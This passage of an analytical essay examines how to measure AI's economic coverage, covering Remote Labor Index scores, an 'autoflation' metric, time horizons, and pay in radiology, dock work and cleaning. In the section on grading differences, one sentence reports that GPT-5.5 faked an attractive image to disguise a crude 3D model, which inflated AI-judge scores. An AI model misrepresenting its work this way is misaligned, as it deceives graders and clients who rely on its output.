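The first results, in October 2025, were very low, and the order of the systems depends on whether we count projects or dollars.

| System | Projects completed, of 240 | Automation rate | Dollars earned | Share of all dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 6 | 2.5% | $1,720 | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 2.1% | $1,280 | 0.9% |
| Grok 4 | 5 | 2.1% | $858 | 0.6% |
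| GPT-5 | 4 | 1.7% | $1,180 | 0.8% |
| ChatGPT agent | 3 | 1.3% | $520 | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 | 0.8% | $210 | 0.1% |

Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 each completed five projects, but Sonnet 4.5 earned about 50% more. GPT-5 completed four and earned $322 more than Grok 4. Mazeika and colleagues also tested GPT-5 in a second set-up, in which it had to operate a desktop computer with a mouse and keyboard. It completed only two projects that way but earned $858, the same amount as Grok 4.

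Every system's share of the dollars is less than its share of the projects. The skewed prices could produce this gap by chance, even if expensive projects are no harder for AI. Half the projects cost $200 or less, so a handful picked at random will usually miss the few very expensive ones. If prices are log-normal, as Mazeika and colleagues find they roughly are, six random projects would be worth $1,720 or less about a third of the time. The six that Manus completed averaged at least $287, above the index's median of $200.

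The skew also makes the dollar measure erratic, because the most expensive project accounts for 16% of all the money. A system that completed it and failed the other 239 would have an automation rate of 0.4% but would earn 13 times as much as Manus.

The graders' reasons for rejecting work are more informative about difficulty than the prices are. About 46% of the AI deliverables were of poor quality, 36% were incomplete and 18% had corrupt or unusable files, and some failed in more than one way. One system delivered an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes. Most of the successes were in audio, images, report writing and code for interactive charts. Mazeika and colleagues attribute many of the failures to AI's inability to check its own work, especially when this means looking closely at a building or playing a game. This limitation applies at any price, since an AI system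 that can't inspect a 3D model will fail at 3D modelling jobs whether they pay $50 or $5,000.

### Autoflation

Mazeika and colleagues propose another measure, "autoflation", which is the fall in the cost of the whole bundle of projects when a buyer uses the cheapest acceptable method for each. If a human is the only one who can do a project, its cost stays the same. If an AI system can do it for less, the AI's cost replaces the human's. The formula is

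autoflation = 1 − Σ min(Hᵢ, Aᵢ) ÷ Σ Hᵢ

Hᵢ is what the professional charged for project i, and Aᵢ is the lowest cost at which any AI system in the test completed it. If every system failed, Aᵢ is infinite, so the formula uses the human price.

Suppose the bundle has three projects, and AI can do the first two.

| Project | Human price | AI cost | Cheapest acceptable method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logo | $100 | $2 | $2 |
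| Floor plan | $300 | $8 | $8 |
| Video game | $1,600 | fails | $1,600 |
| Total | $2,000 | | $1,610 |

The bundle used to cost $2,000 and now costs $1,610, so autoflation is 19.5%. The automation rate is 67%, because AI completes two of the three projects, and dollars earned are $400, or 20% of the original price. The leaderboard in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* instead reports "cost savings", the average percentage saved per project. Here that is the average of 98%, 97.3% and 0%, or 65%. Cost savings is so much higher than autoflation because it counts the logo as much as the game, while autoflation weights each project by its price.

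Autoflation avoids reweighting because the bundle and its human prices stay fixed. Suppose competition from AI cuts the market price of logos to $5 and of floor plans to $10. If the scorer updated the human prices, the bundle would cost $1,615 without AI and $1,610 with it, and autoflation would drop from 19.5% to 0.3%, even though AI could do the same work. With the original prices, it stays at 19.5%. The same combination of old prices and old quantities gave a stable score in the small invented economy.

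Because the formula takes the cheapest result from any system, autoflation can't fall when someone tests another one. It therefore measures what a buyer with access to every system could save, and possibly no single system could save as much. It also remains based on projects that freelancers mostly completed in the early 2020s, at prices that Mazeika and colleagues haven't adjusted for inflation.

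The formula also leaves out what a real buyer would spend on failed AI attempts and on checking whether each result is usable. In the 2025 tests, the average AI attempt cost $2.34 and took a grader 11.4 minutes to assess. At those averages, a client who tried Manus on all 240 projects would have spent about $560 on attempts and 46 hours on checking to avoid paying professionals $1,720. If the checker earned more than about $25 an hour, the client would have lost money.

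### From 2.5% to 41.3%

Scores have risen quickly since then. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, an update by the index's builders, reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 completed 15.8% of the projects. The newsletter Import AI (2026) covered the update in July and gave the figure as 16.1%. Anthropic released a successor, Claude Fable 5.2, in November 2026 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). It scored 41.3%, or about 99 of the 240 projects, according to the results table on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page.

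| System | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Manus (October 2025) | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

Some of the early rise came from better testing conditions. In the first tests with the desktop set-up, a system had one hour by default, and each attempt could cost at most $30. In the update that included Fable 5, the Center for AI Safety allowed up to 24 hours and supplied over 30 professional applications. It also added a second AI agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. The newer conditions are closer to how a firm would use AI on a serious commission, so the 2025 scores probably understated what those systems could do. But Fable 5 scored nearly twice as high as Opus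 4.8 under much the same conditions, which suggests that the models improved a great deal too.

The conditions for those two models differed mainly in budget, which was $50 per project for most systems and $150 for Fable 5, whose computing cost more. The median project on the index cost $200 when a human did it. If Fable 5 used its whole budget on such a project, the client would save only $50, and on a $100 project the human would be cheaper. The Center for AI Safety set the limits high enough that systems would seldom reach them, so typical costs were lower. Still, a project that AI completes at a higher cost than a human counts fully toward the automation rate but adds nothing to autoflation.

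For the newer results, Scale Labs and Anthropic report only automation rates, not dollars earned or autoflation, though Scale Labs defines a dollar measure on its leaderboard. The missing figures could be very different from Fable 5.2's automation rate of 41.3%. The model earned less than 14% of the money if all 99 projects it completed cost $200 or less, but most of it if they were the 99 most expensive. Even an accurate automation rate therefore doesn't show how much AI could save on this kind of work.

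### Two hours of a lawyer's time

If price showed difficulty across trades, AI should do about equally well on work that costs the same. Brand and Burnham provide a rough test of this in their review of benchmarks for Epoch AI. They compare the Remote Labor Index with APEX-Agents, a set of 480 investment banking, management consulting and corporate law tasks from the company Mercor. One task is to work out whether the data exposed in a breach counts as personal data under European law.

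An APEX-Agents task takes an expert about two hours. Brand and Burnham point out that two hours of an experienced corporate lawyer's time could cost more than the average Remote Labor Index project, which takes a freelancer 29 hours. The freelancers averaged about $22 an hour, and a lawyer paid $300 an hour would earn nearly 14 times that. In February 2026, the best AI score was 30% on APEX-Agents and 4% on the Remote Labor Index. Claude Opus 4.6 held both records, so the gap isn't due to a difference between models.

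GDPval's tasks cost less than those of either test, and AI scored higher on them.

| Test | Typical human time | Typical cost of a human | Best score, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-Agents | 2 hours | about $600 at a lawyer's rates | 30% |
| GDPval | 7 hours | $391 | 74% |
| Remote Labor Index | 29 hours | $633 | 4% |

Price puts the three tests in order of difficulty, since AI scores fall as the cost of the tasks rises, but this order depends on the assumed rate of $300 an hour. At $320 an hour, APEX-Agents would be the most expensive of the three but still have the middle score. Human time doesn't order the tests by difficulty, because AI did best on the tasks of medium length. All three scores are out of date, but they are useful here because they come from the same month.

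The tests differ in other ways that affect the scores. About 90% of APEX-Agents tasks require a written answer, while projects on the Remote Labor Index mostly call for images, sound, video or 3D models, which current systems handle less well than text. Some of the freelance projects were also harder for AI because the desktop set-up ran on Linux, which doesn't support popular programs such as Photoshop and Fusion 360, so systems had to use less capable substitutes.

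AI scored more than seven times as high on the office work in APEX-Agents as on the freelance projects, even though other differences should have made APEX-Agents harder. Its builders used language models to make the tasks harder for AI. They also filled the folders with irrelevant documents from other clients and projects, while freelance projects come with only the files the job requires. AI systems taking the test can't use the web, and Brand and Burnham suspect that its 79 special-purpose tools hold them back.

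Differences in grading might explain part of the gap. On APEX-Agents, an AI model checks each answer against a list of facts, whereas people judge whole deliverables on the Remote Labor Index. The Center for AI Safety tried using an AI judge for the freelance projects, after adjusting it to match human decisions on older systems. It scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, compared with 6.3% from human judges, and Opus 4.8 at 18.8%, compared with 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, but its actual 3D model was crude and misshapen, which a judge would notice only by opening the 3D model. Checking facts in a legal memo is much easier, so the AI judge on APEX-Agents may be fairly accurate, but the two benchmarks use different standards of success.

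There are too many differences for the comparison to show how much harder a freelance project is than a legal task, but it does show that $600 of work in one market can't be treated as equivalent to $600 of work in another. A benchmark that added up both kinds of work in dollars would give a day and a half or two days of animation less weight than one short legal question, without any evidence that the question was harder.

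### Hours as an alternative to dollars

Price is a better measure of difficulty within the Remote Labor Index. Freelancers charged more for longer projects, and the correlation between hours and price is 0.785 on logarithmic scales, so hours account for about 62% of the variation in the logarithm of price. Brand and Burnham take this as some evidence that the reported hours are realistic. But freelancers reported both figures themselves, and any who calculated a "fair price" by multiplying hours by a usual rate would have created part of the correlation. There are also clear exceptions. The most expensive of the ten public projects, an apartment interior design, took 22 hours, while the earbud animations took 60 hours and cost less.

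If price mostly reflects hours, a benchmark could use hours directly and avoid differences in pay between trades. The research organisation METR does this with its "time horizon". Kwa and colleagues gave 170 tasks, mainly in software, to AI systems and timed skilled people doing most of them. They then fitted a curve for each system:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × (log h − log t)))

Here t is the time a task takes a person, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is 50%, so h is the system's time horizon. OpenAI's o3 model had a horizon of about 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that systems succeeded 80% of the time only on tasks four to six times shorter than their 50% horizon. Taking the middle figure of five, o3 would succeed 80% of the time on 22-minute tasks, 50% on 110-minute tasks and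 36% on 220-minute tasks.

On these tasks, the logarithm of human time explained about 80% of the variation in average success rates between tasks. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) calls human time a "common currency" for comparing very different tasks. It presents the clear trend, a doubling of the horizon roughly every seven months from 2019, as a sign that METR is measuring something real. By February 2026, METR put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, according to a table from the Federal Reserve (2026).

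These time-horizon estimates have wide margins of error. In a note on the limits of the method, METR (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The test set was running out of long tasks that the best models failed.

How long a job takes also depends on who does it. Kwa and colleagues compared how long outside contractors and the regular maintainers of METR's own software took to fix the same problems. The contractors took 5 to 18 times longer because they didn't know the code. AI did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would. A one-hour job for a maintainer could therefore be a one-day job on METR's scale.

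Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that the scale is uneven even for software. They estimated each task's difficulty from which systems had solved it and compared this with the time the task takes a human. Difficulty rose steadily with time across most of the range but was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A system whose horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both horizons grow tenfold.

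METR's chart may be a good record of progress in software even where its figures in minutes or hours are misleading. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each system's general ability at the tasks without converting it into hours. When they rescaled these estimates to fit METR's, the two sets of results were almost identical.

### Where human time fails

Outside software, how long a job takes a person often predicts very little about whether AI can do it. When the Center for AI Safety grouped the Remote Labor Index's projects by how long they took a professional, newer models' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly with length. Transcribing music and testing a fast-moving game are quick for a skilled person but beyond current systems, while some digital art and coding that would take a person hours takes AI minutes. The center therefore decided not to report time horizons for the index.

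Other tests have produced similar results. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had already found only a weak link between how long video-understanding tasks take people and how often AI succeeds at them. They describe a similarly weak link in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), by Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, which covers a broad range of labour-market tasks. In *CFAgentBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on construction finance, the tasks that people finished fastest were the hardest for AI. None of the three agents could do them correctly five times out of five. The test has only 40 tasks, so this reversal may not hold for construction finance in general.

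When the link between task length and difficulty is weak, a time horizon can also make progress look far greater than it is. Suppose a system's success rate on tasks of a certain length rises from 50% to 57%. If doubling a task's length cuts success from 50% to 36%, as in the o3 example, the system's horizon grows by about 40%. If the curve is ten times flatter, so that doubling the length cuts success only to 48.5%, the same improvement makes the horizon about 26 times longer. On the Remote Labor Index, longer projects aren't harder at all, so no meaningful horizon can be calculated.

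METR doesn't claim that its software results apply to all work. It compared horizons in several fields in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) because its original tasks covered so few. In the current version of *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that horizons on economically valuable tasks probably vary by several orders of magnitude. A system with an eight-hour horizon in software might therefore have one of a few minutes in another field.

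These failures also weaken the case for price, since price on the Remote Labor Index mostly reflects hours. They don't settle the question, because the other 38% of the variation in price comes from differences in what freelancers earned per hour. A high hourly rate might be a sign of skills that AI lacks, so price could predict AI's success where hours don't. Even if hours had no correlation with success, price could still have a correlation of up to 0.62 with it, in either direction, given the correlation of 0.785 between hours and price.

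The comparison with APEX-Agents is a reason to doubt that higher hourly pay means harder work for AI. AI did much better at the tasks of lawyers, bankers and consultants than at those of freelance animators, who earn far less per hour. Much of the higher-paid work is reading and writing, which language models are good at, while animators need to see whether a movement looks right.

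## Radiologists, dockworkers and cleaners: what sets their pay

Comparing lawyers with animators by pay is misleading partly because pay depends on who is allowed to do the work, how well the workers can bargain, and how many people could replace them, as well as on how hard the work is. Regulation and limited training places affect radiologists' pay, bargaining power affects dockworkers' pay, and a plentiful supply of workers affects cleaners' pay.

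### How well AI reads scans

Radiologists are doctors who interpret X-rays, CT scans and other medical images. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training them, because AI would do the job better within five years, or ten at most. He has since said he meant only image analysis (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*).

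On image analysis alone, he was not far off. In September 2025 a lab at Ashoka University in India released Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE), a test of difficult cases. Radiologists got 83% right and the best AI model about 30%. Within three months Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro had reached 57%, the lab reported in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*. On a new set of 200 cases in 2026, the same family of models was almost as accurate as the radiologists, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*.

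The radiologists still clearly beat the best AI on the new test's main score, with 988.7 points out of 2,000 against 758 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. This score depends on confidence as well as accuracy. A confident right answer earns full points, a confident wrong one loses as many, and "I don't know" earns nothing. With 200 cases at ten points each, a model that answers everything with full confidence and gets 120 right scores 1,200 − 800, or 400, while one that gets only 100 right but answers "I don't know" to the rest scores 1,000. Several models would have scored much higher if they had answered "I don't know" more often. Newer models have come out since, so 758 is a minimum for what AI can do today.

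Harrison.ai, which makes radiology software, tested its specialised model on a mock version of the exam that British radiologists take. One version of the model passed 10 of 16 exam papers, according to Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026, *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report*). OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 passed none, but the company had switched off GPT-5.4's reasoning and cut Claude off after 100 tokens, or about 75 words. Mall and colleagues also cite an outside evaluation of the company's previous model, run by a Boston hospital group and the American College of Radiology. Reviewers rated 65.4% of that model's draft reports as clinically acceptable, compared with 79.6% of the radiologists' reports.

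The strongest evidence from real practice comes from breast screening. In MASAI, a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, AI rated the risk in each mammogram to decide whether one radiologist or the usual two should read it, according to Lund University. It also marked suspicious areas. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that screening with AI support detected 29% more cancers and reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%. A doctor still looked at every image, so the trial measured how well doctors and AI work together.

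A Norwegian study comes closer to testing AI alone. Researchers ran a commercial system on 30,724 past examinations to estimate the effect of having radiologists read only those it rated high-risk. This could have cut human reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found, according to Yao and Chae (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*.

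A tool's performance can drop by as much as 20 percentage points on another hospital's data, according to Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. Even a slightly different scanner can cause a drop. AI is therefore close to radiologists at naming what is in an image, but further behind at recognising which images it should leave to someone else.

### Radiologists' pay and the doctor's signature

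Radiologists' pay rose while AI was getting better at reading scans. They earned $571,000 on average in 2025, up 9% in a year, according to a survey that Quiroz-Gutierrez cites. Mousa gives a slightly earlier average of $520,000, 48% above the 2015 level, which implies about $350,000 in 2015. Pay therefore grew about 63% over the decade, or roughly 20% after inflation. The number of active radiologists in the US also grew about 10%, so their combined pay rose nearly 80% before inflation.

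Employers want more radiologists than they can find. In May 2026 a recruiting platform counted 7,469 open posts, including 1,470 that had been open for more than 60 days. US training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in 2025, only 4% more than the year before. The open posts equal about six years of new trainees, although radiologists changing employers will fill some of those posts.

Three kinds of rule keep a doctor in the process even where AI could read the scan:

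- Approval. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a company sell a tool that assists a doctor if it matches tools already on the market. A tool that works alone must also prove that it will refuse any scan it can't handle.
- Payment. Medicare and Medicaid, the public health insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final read.
- Liability. Many malpractice insurers refuse to cover a diagnosis that software made on its own, so a hospital would have to pay for any mistakes itself.

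Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, thinks the rules are what protect radiologists' jobs. "We could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment," he said, quoted in AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk*. The article disagrees, arguing that patients would bear the risk. Both sides have an interest, since Katz pays radiologists' salaries and AuntMinnie is a news site for people who work in radiology. European regulators may already have gone further than American ones. According to Blake (2026), in *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports*, the company Vara received certification in September 2026 to report normal mammograms in 32 countries without a radiologist's review.

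There is good reason for the rules, because one software fault could harm thousands of patients before anyone noticed. The overconfidence that RadLE measures is also a good reason to want a doctor's signature. But a rule can stay in place after the weakness that justified it is gone, and radiologists' salaries would not show that anything had changed.

Payment rules can also spread a tool that doesn't work. In 2001 Medicare began paying for early software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms, and radiologists who used it got $7 more per screening. By 2010 they used it for about 74% of US mammograms. Yet in a study of 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics, the clinics that adopted such software did 20% more biopsies and found no more cancer, as Mousa recounts. Medicare ended the extra payment in 2018. For over a decade, the software's wide use was misleading evidence of its ability. Reimbursement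 still determines which imaging tools spread, according to a market report covered in Imaging Technology News' *MedScout Releases '27 Radiology Market Outlook* (2026).

### The rest of the job, and more scans

A rival explanation for radiologists' good fortune is that reading scans is only part of their job. Researchers who followed radiologists in three hospitals in 2012 found that they spent 36% of their time interpreting images and the rest on work such as supervising examinations, advising other doctors and teaching. If AI had taken over all the reading, the same radiologists could have done 56% more of everything else (1 ÷ 0.64). However, a commenter on Mousa's essay points out that many radiologists now work from home and do almost nothing but read images, so 36% is probably too low for them.

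AI may not save much of the reading time either. Tools that flag possible problems can slow radiologists down because somebody has to check which flags are false, as Curtis Langlotz of Stanford University explains in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026). Tools that draft the whole report might help more. Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026) describes a preliminary study, released by the company Aidoc, in which radiologists had clinically important discrepancies in 2.4% of their CT reports when they worked with AI drafts and 4.4% when they didn't. Those figures measure quality, but a hospital short of staff also needs to know how many minutes each draft saves.

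Demand for scans has also grown. When Vancouver General Hospital replaced film with digital images, its radiologists became 27% more productive at X-rays and 98% more productive at CT scans within a year, and nobody lost a job. In the US, imaging per insured patient rose 60% between 2000 and 2008. Results that had taken three days now took about a day and a half, and doctors ordered more scans at each visit because they found new uses for them as they became easier to get.

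Growing demand alone can't explain radiologists' high pay, because it raises pay for long only if new workers are slow to arrive. US demand for home care aides is growing quickly too. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects their number to rise 17% between 2024 and 2034, but the median aide earned only about $34,900 in 2024. A new aide can start after a few weeks of training, while a radiologist needs medical school and then about five years in a hospital programme with a limited number of places. Radiologists' salaries are high because more scans and a varied job keep demand high, while the shortage of training places and the rules on who may sign reports limit supply.

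Britain has 32% fewer senior radiologists than it needs, according to the Royal College of Radiologists, and demand for imaging grew by 8% in 2024 while the workforce grew by 4.7%. A shortage like this should push pay up, but most British radiologists work for the National Health Service, which sets pay nationally. Consultants in England, the most senior doctors, earned basic salaries of roughly £110,000 to £145,000 ($145,000 to $195,000) in 2025–26. Some earn more from extra shifts and private work, and American salaries are higher in general, but neither fact easily explains why American radiologists earn about three times as much. A scorer who used American wages would give an AI system about three times as much credit for reading a chest X-ray as one who used British wages, even though the X-ray is no harder to read in the United States.

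### What a licence adds

The effect of licensing on pay is hard to measure by comparing licensed and unlicensed workers, because dentists and waiters, for example, differ in many other ways. In *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (2023), Kleiner and Soltas instead compared the same occupations across states that license them to different degrees. They estimated that moving an occupation from fully unlicensed to fully licensed raises wages by about 15% and cuts employment by about 29%.

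The 15% is at least partly compensation for the training that licences usually require. Kleiner and Soltas estimated that the higher wages repay workers for only about 60% of what this training costs them. Some of the premium may also reflect better work. But an occupation's core work is much the same from state to state, so an AI system's ability to do it is also much the same.

The method can't produce a figure for radiologists, because every state licenses doctors. If their premium were also 15%, it would account for about $74,000 of the $571,000, so the licence itself probably explains only a small part of their pay. The limit on training places, the length of the training, the payment rules and the small number of people able and willing to do the job could all matter more.

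### Dockworkers

In October 2024 the International Longshoremen's Association, the union of dockworkers on the US East and Gulf Coasts, went on strike. After three days the employers agreed to raise pay by 62% over six years. The contract raises the base rate from $39 to $63 an hour, according to gCaptain's *US East and Gulf Coast Dockworkers Ratify New Six Year Contract*. The contract covers 24,000 workers at 14 ports and runs until September 2030. An analysis by the Journal of Commerce, published by S&P Global, put the added labour cost at $4.95 billion through 2030.

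The two sides kept arguing about automation until January 2025. FreightWaves' *ILA members overwhelmingly approve new contract covering East, Gulf coast ports* reports that the final contract lets employers introduce limited automated equipment if they also guarantee union jobs. In the ILA's announcement of the signing (2025), the union and the employers both called the contract a "win-win" because it protects existing jobs and sets out a framework for new technology.

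The raise gives dock work more weight in any measure based on wages. Dockworkers under this contract worked 47.8 million hours in 2023. Those hours cost $1.9 billion at the old base rate and would cost $3.0 billion at the 2030 rate. If pay elsewhere grows by 3.5% a year, dock work's weight relative to other work will still rise by about 31%, and a machine that could move containers in 2024 would get that much more credit in 2030 for moving the same containers.

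Machines have long been able to do much of a dockworker's job. A terminal in Rotterdam began moving containers with driverless vehicles in 1993, and Shanghai opened a very large automated terminal in 2017. The vehicles at these terminals follow fixed routes in fenced yards, which suit machines much better than a city street or a kitchen. People still do some jobs, such as securing containers on the ship.

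The union explains only part of the difference between Rotterdam and New York, because automation isn't always worth the investment. The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body, concluded in *Container Port Automation* (2021) that automated ports are generally no more productive than conventional ones. The consultancy McKinsey found in *The future of automated ports* (2018) that operating costs at automated terminals fell by 15–35%, but productivity also fell by 7–15%. An American port could reasonably keep its drivers even if the contract allowed it to replace them.

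Dockworkers on both coasts can stop a large share of the country's trade by striking, and shipping companies have few other ways to land the goods. Limits on automation don't explain dockworkers' high pay. According to S&P Global, the West Coast dockworkers, who have a separate union, had accepted automated terminals in earlier contracts and tried with little success to offset those concessions in their 2023 negotiations. They still earned about $55 an hour in 2024, when the East Coast rate was $39.

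Few unions have this much power. In *Unions and Inequality over the Twentieth Century* (2021), Farber, Herbst and colleagues used household surveys going back to 1936 to compare union and non-union households with similar education, age and other characteristics. Union households had incomes roughly 10–20% higher throughout the period. This gap might overstate how much unions raise incomes, since higher-paying firms and better-paid workers could be more likely to be unionized.

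*Economic Impacts of New Unionization on Private Sector Employers* (DiNardo and Lee, 2004) deals with this problem by comparing workplaces where employees narrowly voted for a union with workplaces where they narrowly voted against one. Chance largely decides such close votes, so the two groups should otherwise be alike. The effect on wages was close to zero. This result applies to new unions with bare majorities between 1984 and 2001, and it doesn't contradict the dockworkers' 62%. A union that wins by a few votes at one factory can't threaten much, but the ILA covers every major port from Boston to Texas, and nearly 99% of its voting members backed the contract.

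### Cleaners and care workers

In the US, the median janitor or building cleaner earned about $17.30 an hour in 2024, and the median home care aide about $16.80. Both jobs involve many tasks that are hard for machines. A cleaner walks into an unfamiliar room, tells rubbish from somebody's paperwork, and wipes around a glass without knocking it over. An aide helps a frail person out of a bath. Most healthy adults can learn these tasks, so employers can usually find someone at a low wage.

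The US has about 4.3 million home care aides, who would earn about $150 billion a year if they all worked full time at the median wage, though many don't. Its roughly 40,000 radiologists earn about $23 billion. A robot that could do everything an aide does would therefore add several times as much to AI's economic coverage as a system that could do everything a radiologist does, even though each aide earns far less. But an hour of care would count for only about a sixteenth as much as an hour of radiology, assuming equal working hours, and nobody has shown that care is a sixteenth as hard for a machine.

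Some employers can also hold pay down because workers have few other places to go. In *Employer Consolidation and Wages* (2021), Prager and Schmitt compared changes in pay after US hospital mergers with changes in areas that had no merger. Where a merger greatly reduced competition between hospitals, nurses and pharmacy workers earned 6.8% less four years later than they otherwise would have. Prager and Schmitt found no clear effect on hospital workers such as cleaners and kitchen staff, who can take similar jobs in hotels or offices.

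Cleaners' wages are therefore low mainly because many people can do the work, and the nurses' 6.8% loss came from having fewer employers who could hire them. A scorer using wages from those areas would give a nursing robot less credit after the hospitals merged than before, even though nursing hadn't become easier.

### Moravec's paradox

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that computers could match adults at intelligence tests or draughts fairly easily, but that giving them a one-year-old's ability to see and move was difficult or impossible. He attributed this difference to evolution. Sight and movement have been evolving in animals for hundreds of millions of years, so these abilities are highly developed and we use them without effort. Abstract reasoning is recent, so we are bad at it and find it hard.

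If that is right, wages could be a misleading guide to which abilities are hard to automate. Employers pay little for the ancient abilities, because nearly everybody inherits them, and a lot for the recent ones, because few people are good at them. But the recent abilities should be easier to automate.

Another, more practical explanation is a lack of training data. Developers trained language models on enormous amounts of existing text, but nobody had collected a comparable record of how it feels to grip a wet plate. If missing data is the main obstacle, companies can pay people to collect it, and the paradox might fade within years. More data will help less if the main obstacle is that seeing and moving are inherently difficult.

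Robots made progress in 2025. In April, Physical Intelligence showed a robot tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. In November, the company reported that a newer model, trained partly on its own practice, could make espresso drinks, assemble cardboard boxes and fold laundry. The practice more than doubled the robot's output per hour on some of the hardest tasks. But a demonstration doesn't show how often a robot would succeed in an ordinary house.

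The BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest run by researchers at Stanford University, measured success more systematically. Teams trained software to control a simulated robot in 50 household activities, such as putting away groceries, many of which took several minutes. Most adults could do nearly all of these activities without instruction. The organisers provided 10,000 recorded human demonstrations. At the end of 2025, the winning team scored 26%, including partial credit for unfinished activities.

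These results support Moravec for that date, but the 26% could rise. AI's score on the Remote Labor Index went from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year, and robots could improve as quickly. If a robot learned to clean any house at the end of 2027, nobody could have predicted it from cleaners' wages in 2026, because those wages were low for reasons unrelated to robots.

The paradox also doesn't hold for every task. Some tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as sorting a short list of names, and some are hard for both, such as predicting next year's share prices. People rarely mention these because they aren't surprising. Radiology doesn't fit neatly either, because it is mostly expert seeing, which should be hard for machines, yet it takes people a decade to learn and pays extremely well.

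### What pay shows about skill, and whether it applies to machines

In a review of studies from 139 countries, Psacharopoulos and Patrinos (2018) found that each extra year of schooling goes with about 9% higher earnings. But employers may partly reward the credential itself, whatever its holder can do, so a direct test of skill is better evidence of whether pay reflects skill.

In *Returns to Skills around the World*, Hanushek, Schwerdt and colleagues (2015) used a survey in which adults in 22 countries took the same tests of numeracy, literacy and problem-solving and reported their earnings. Among full-time workers aged 35 to 54, those who scored one standard deviation higher in numeracy earned 18% more on average. (One standard deviation is the gap between a person in the middle and someone who does better than about 84% of people.) This doesn't prove that numeracy caused the higher pay,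 since numerate people may have other advantages, but the link remained when the team used different measures of skill and earnings.

Wages therefore carry some information about what people find hard. If everybody could do difficult arithmetic, employers wouldn't need to pay extra for it. But the premium was between 12% and 15% in all the Nordic countries and 28% in the US, and it tended to be lower where more workers belonged to unions and where the law protected jobs more strongly. The test was the same everywhere, so much of the difference between countries must come from how their labour markets price a skill.

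Numeracy is also an awkward example to apply to machines. Calculators have been far better than people at arithmetic for half a century, but employers went on paying for numeracy long after arithmetic, its most mechanical part, had become almost free. The survey also tests reading charts and choosing the right calculation, which machines took much longer to learn.

The three occupations in this section point the same way.

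| Work | Pay in the US | What machines have done |
|---|---|---|
| Reading scans | $571,000 a year on average (whole job) | Nearly matched radiologists' accuracy on difficult cases (2026) |
| Moving containers in a yard | $39 an hour in 2024, rising to $63 | Done it commercially since 1993 |
| Cleaning and tidying homes | About $17 an hour (building cleaners) | Tidied some unfamiliar rooms, and scored 26% in simulated housework (2025) |

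Machines do the best-paid of these three jobs well and have struggled most with the worst-paid. Three occupations chosen for their unusual pay can't establish a general rule. Bouquet and Sheffi's estimates imply that work exposed to language models pays 50% more, which fits the same pattern, but this is weaker evidence than a test would be and doesn't cover robots.

High pay does not necessarily mean that work is easy for AI. Radiologists beat every model on RadLE's main score because they were better at judging when they might be wrong, and that judgement may be part of what hospitals pay for. Within a single trade, pay could also rise with difficulty for both people and machines, as task length does in software. A scorer might therefore learn something about the difficulty of programming tasks by comparing the wages of the junior and senior programmers who do them.

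Pay comparisons between trades are much less reliable. A radiologist earns about 16 times as much as a home care aide, and the gap reflects rare skill, long training, limited training places, payment rules and the number of people willing to do care work. Testing an AI system on both jobs would show which it could do, but the pay ratio wouldn't help predict the result.

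## Prescription renewals and driverless cars: able, used and allowed

However much weight a task gets, a scorer still has to decide whether AI covers it. Prescription renewals show how hard this can be. In 2023, researchers rated renewing a prescription as something a language model could speed up. Anthropic later looked for people using its AI this way and found none. In January 2026, Utah began letting an AI system renew prescriptions under supervision.

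### A task nobody seemed to give to AI

In 2023 Tyna Eloundou and three colleagues rated the tasks in O*NET by how much a language model could speed them up. A task scored 1 if a model alone could make it at least twice as fast, 0.5 if the model would also need extra software, and 0 otherwise. "Authorize drug refills and provide prescription information to pharmacies" scored 1.

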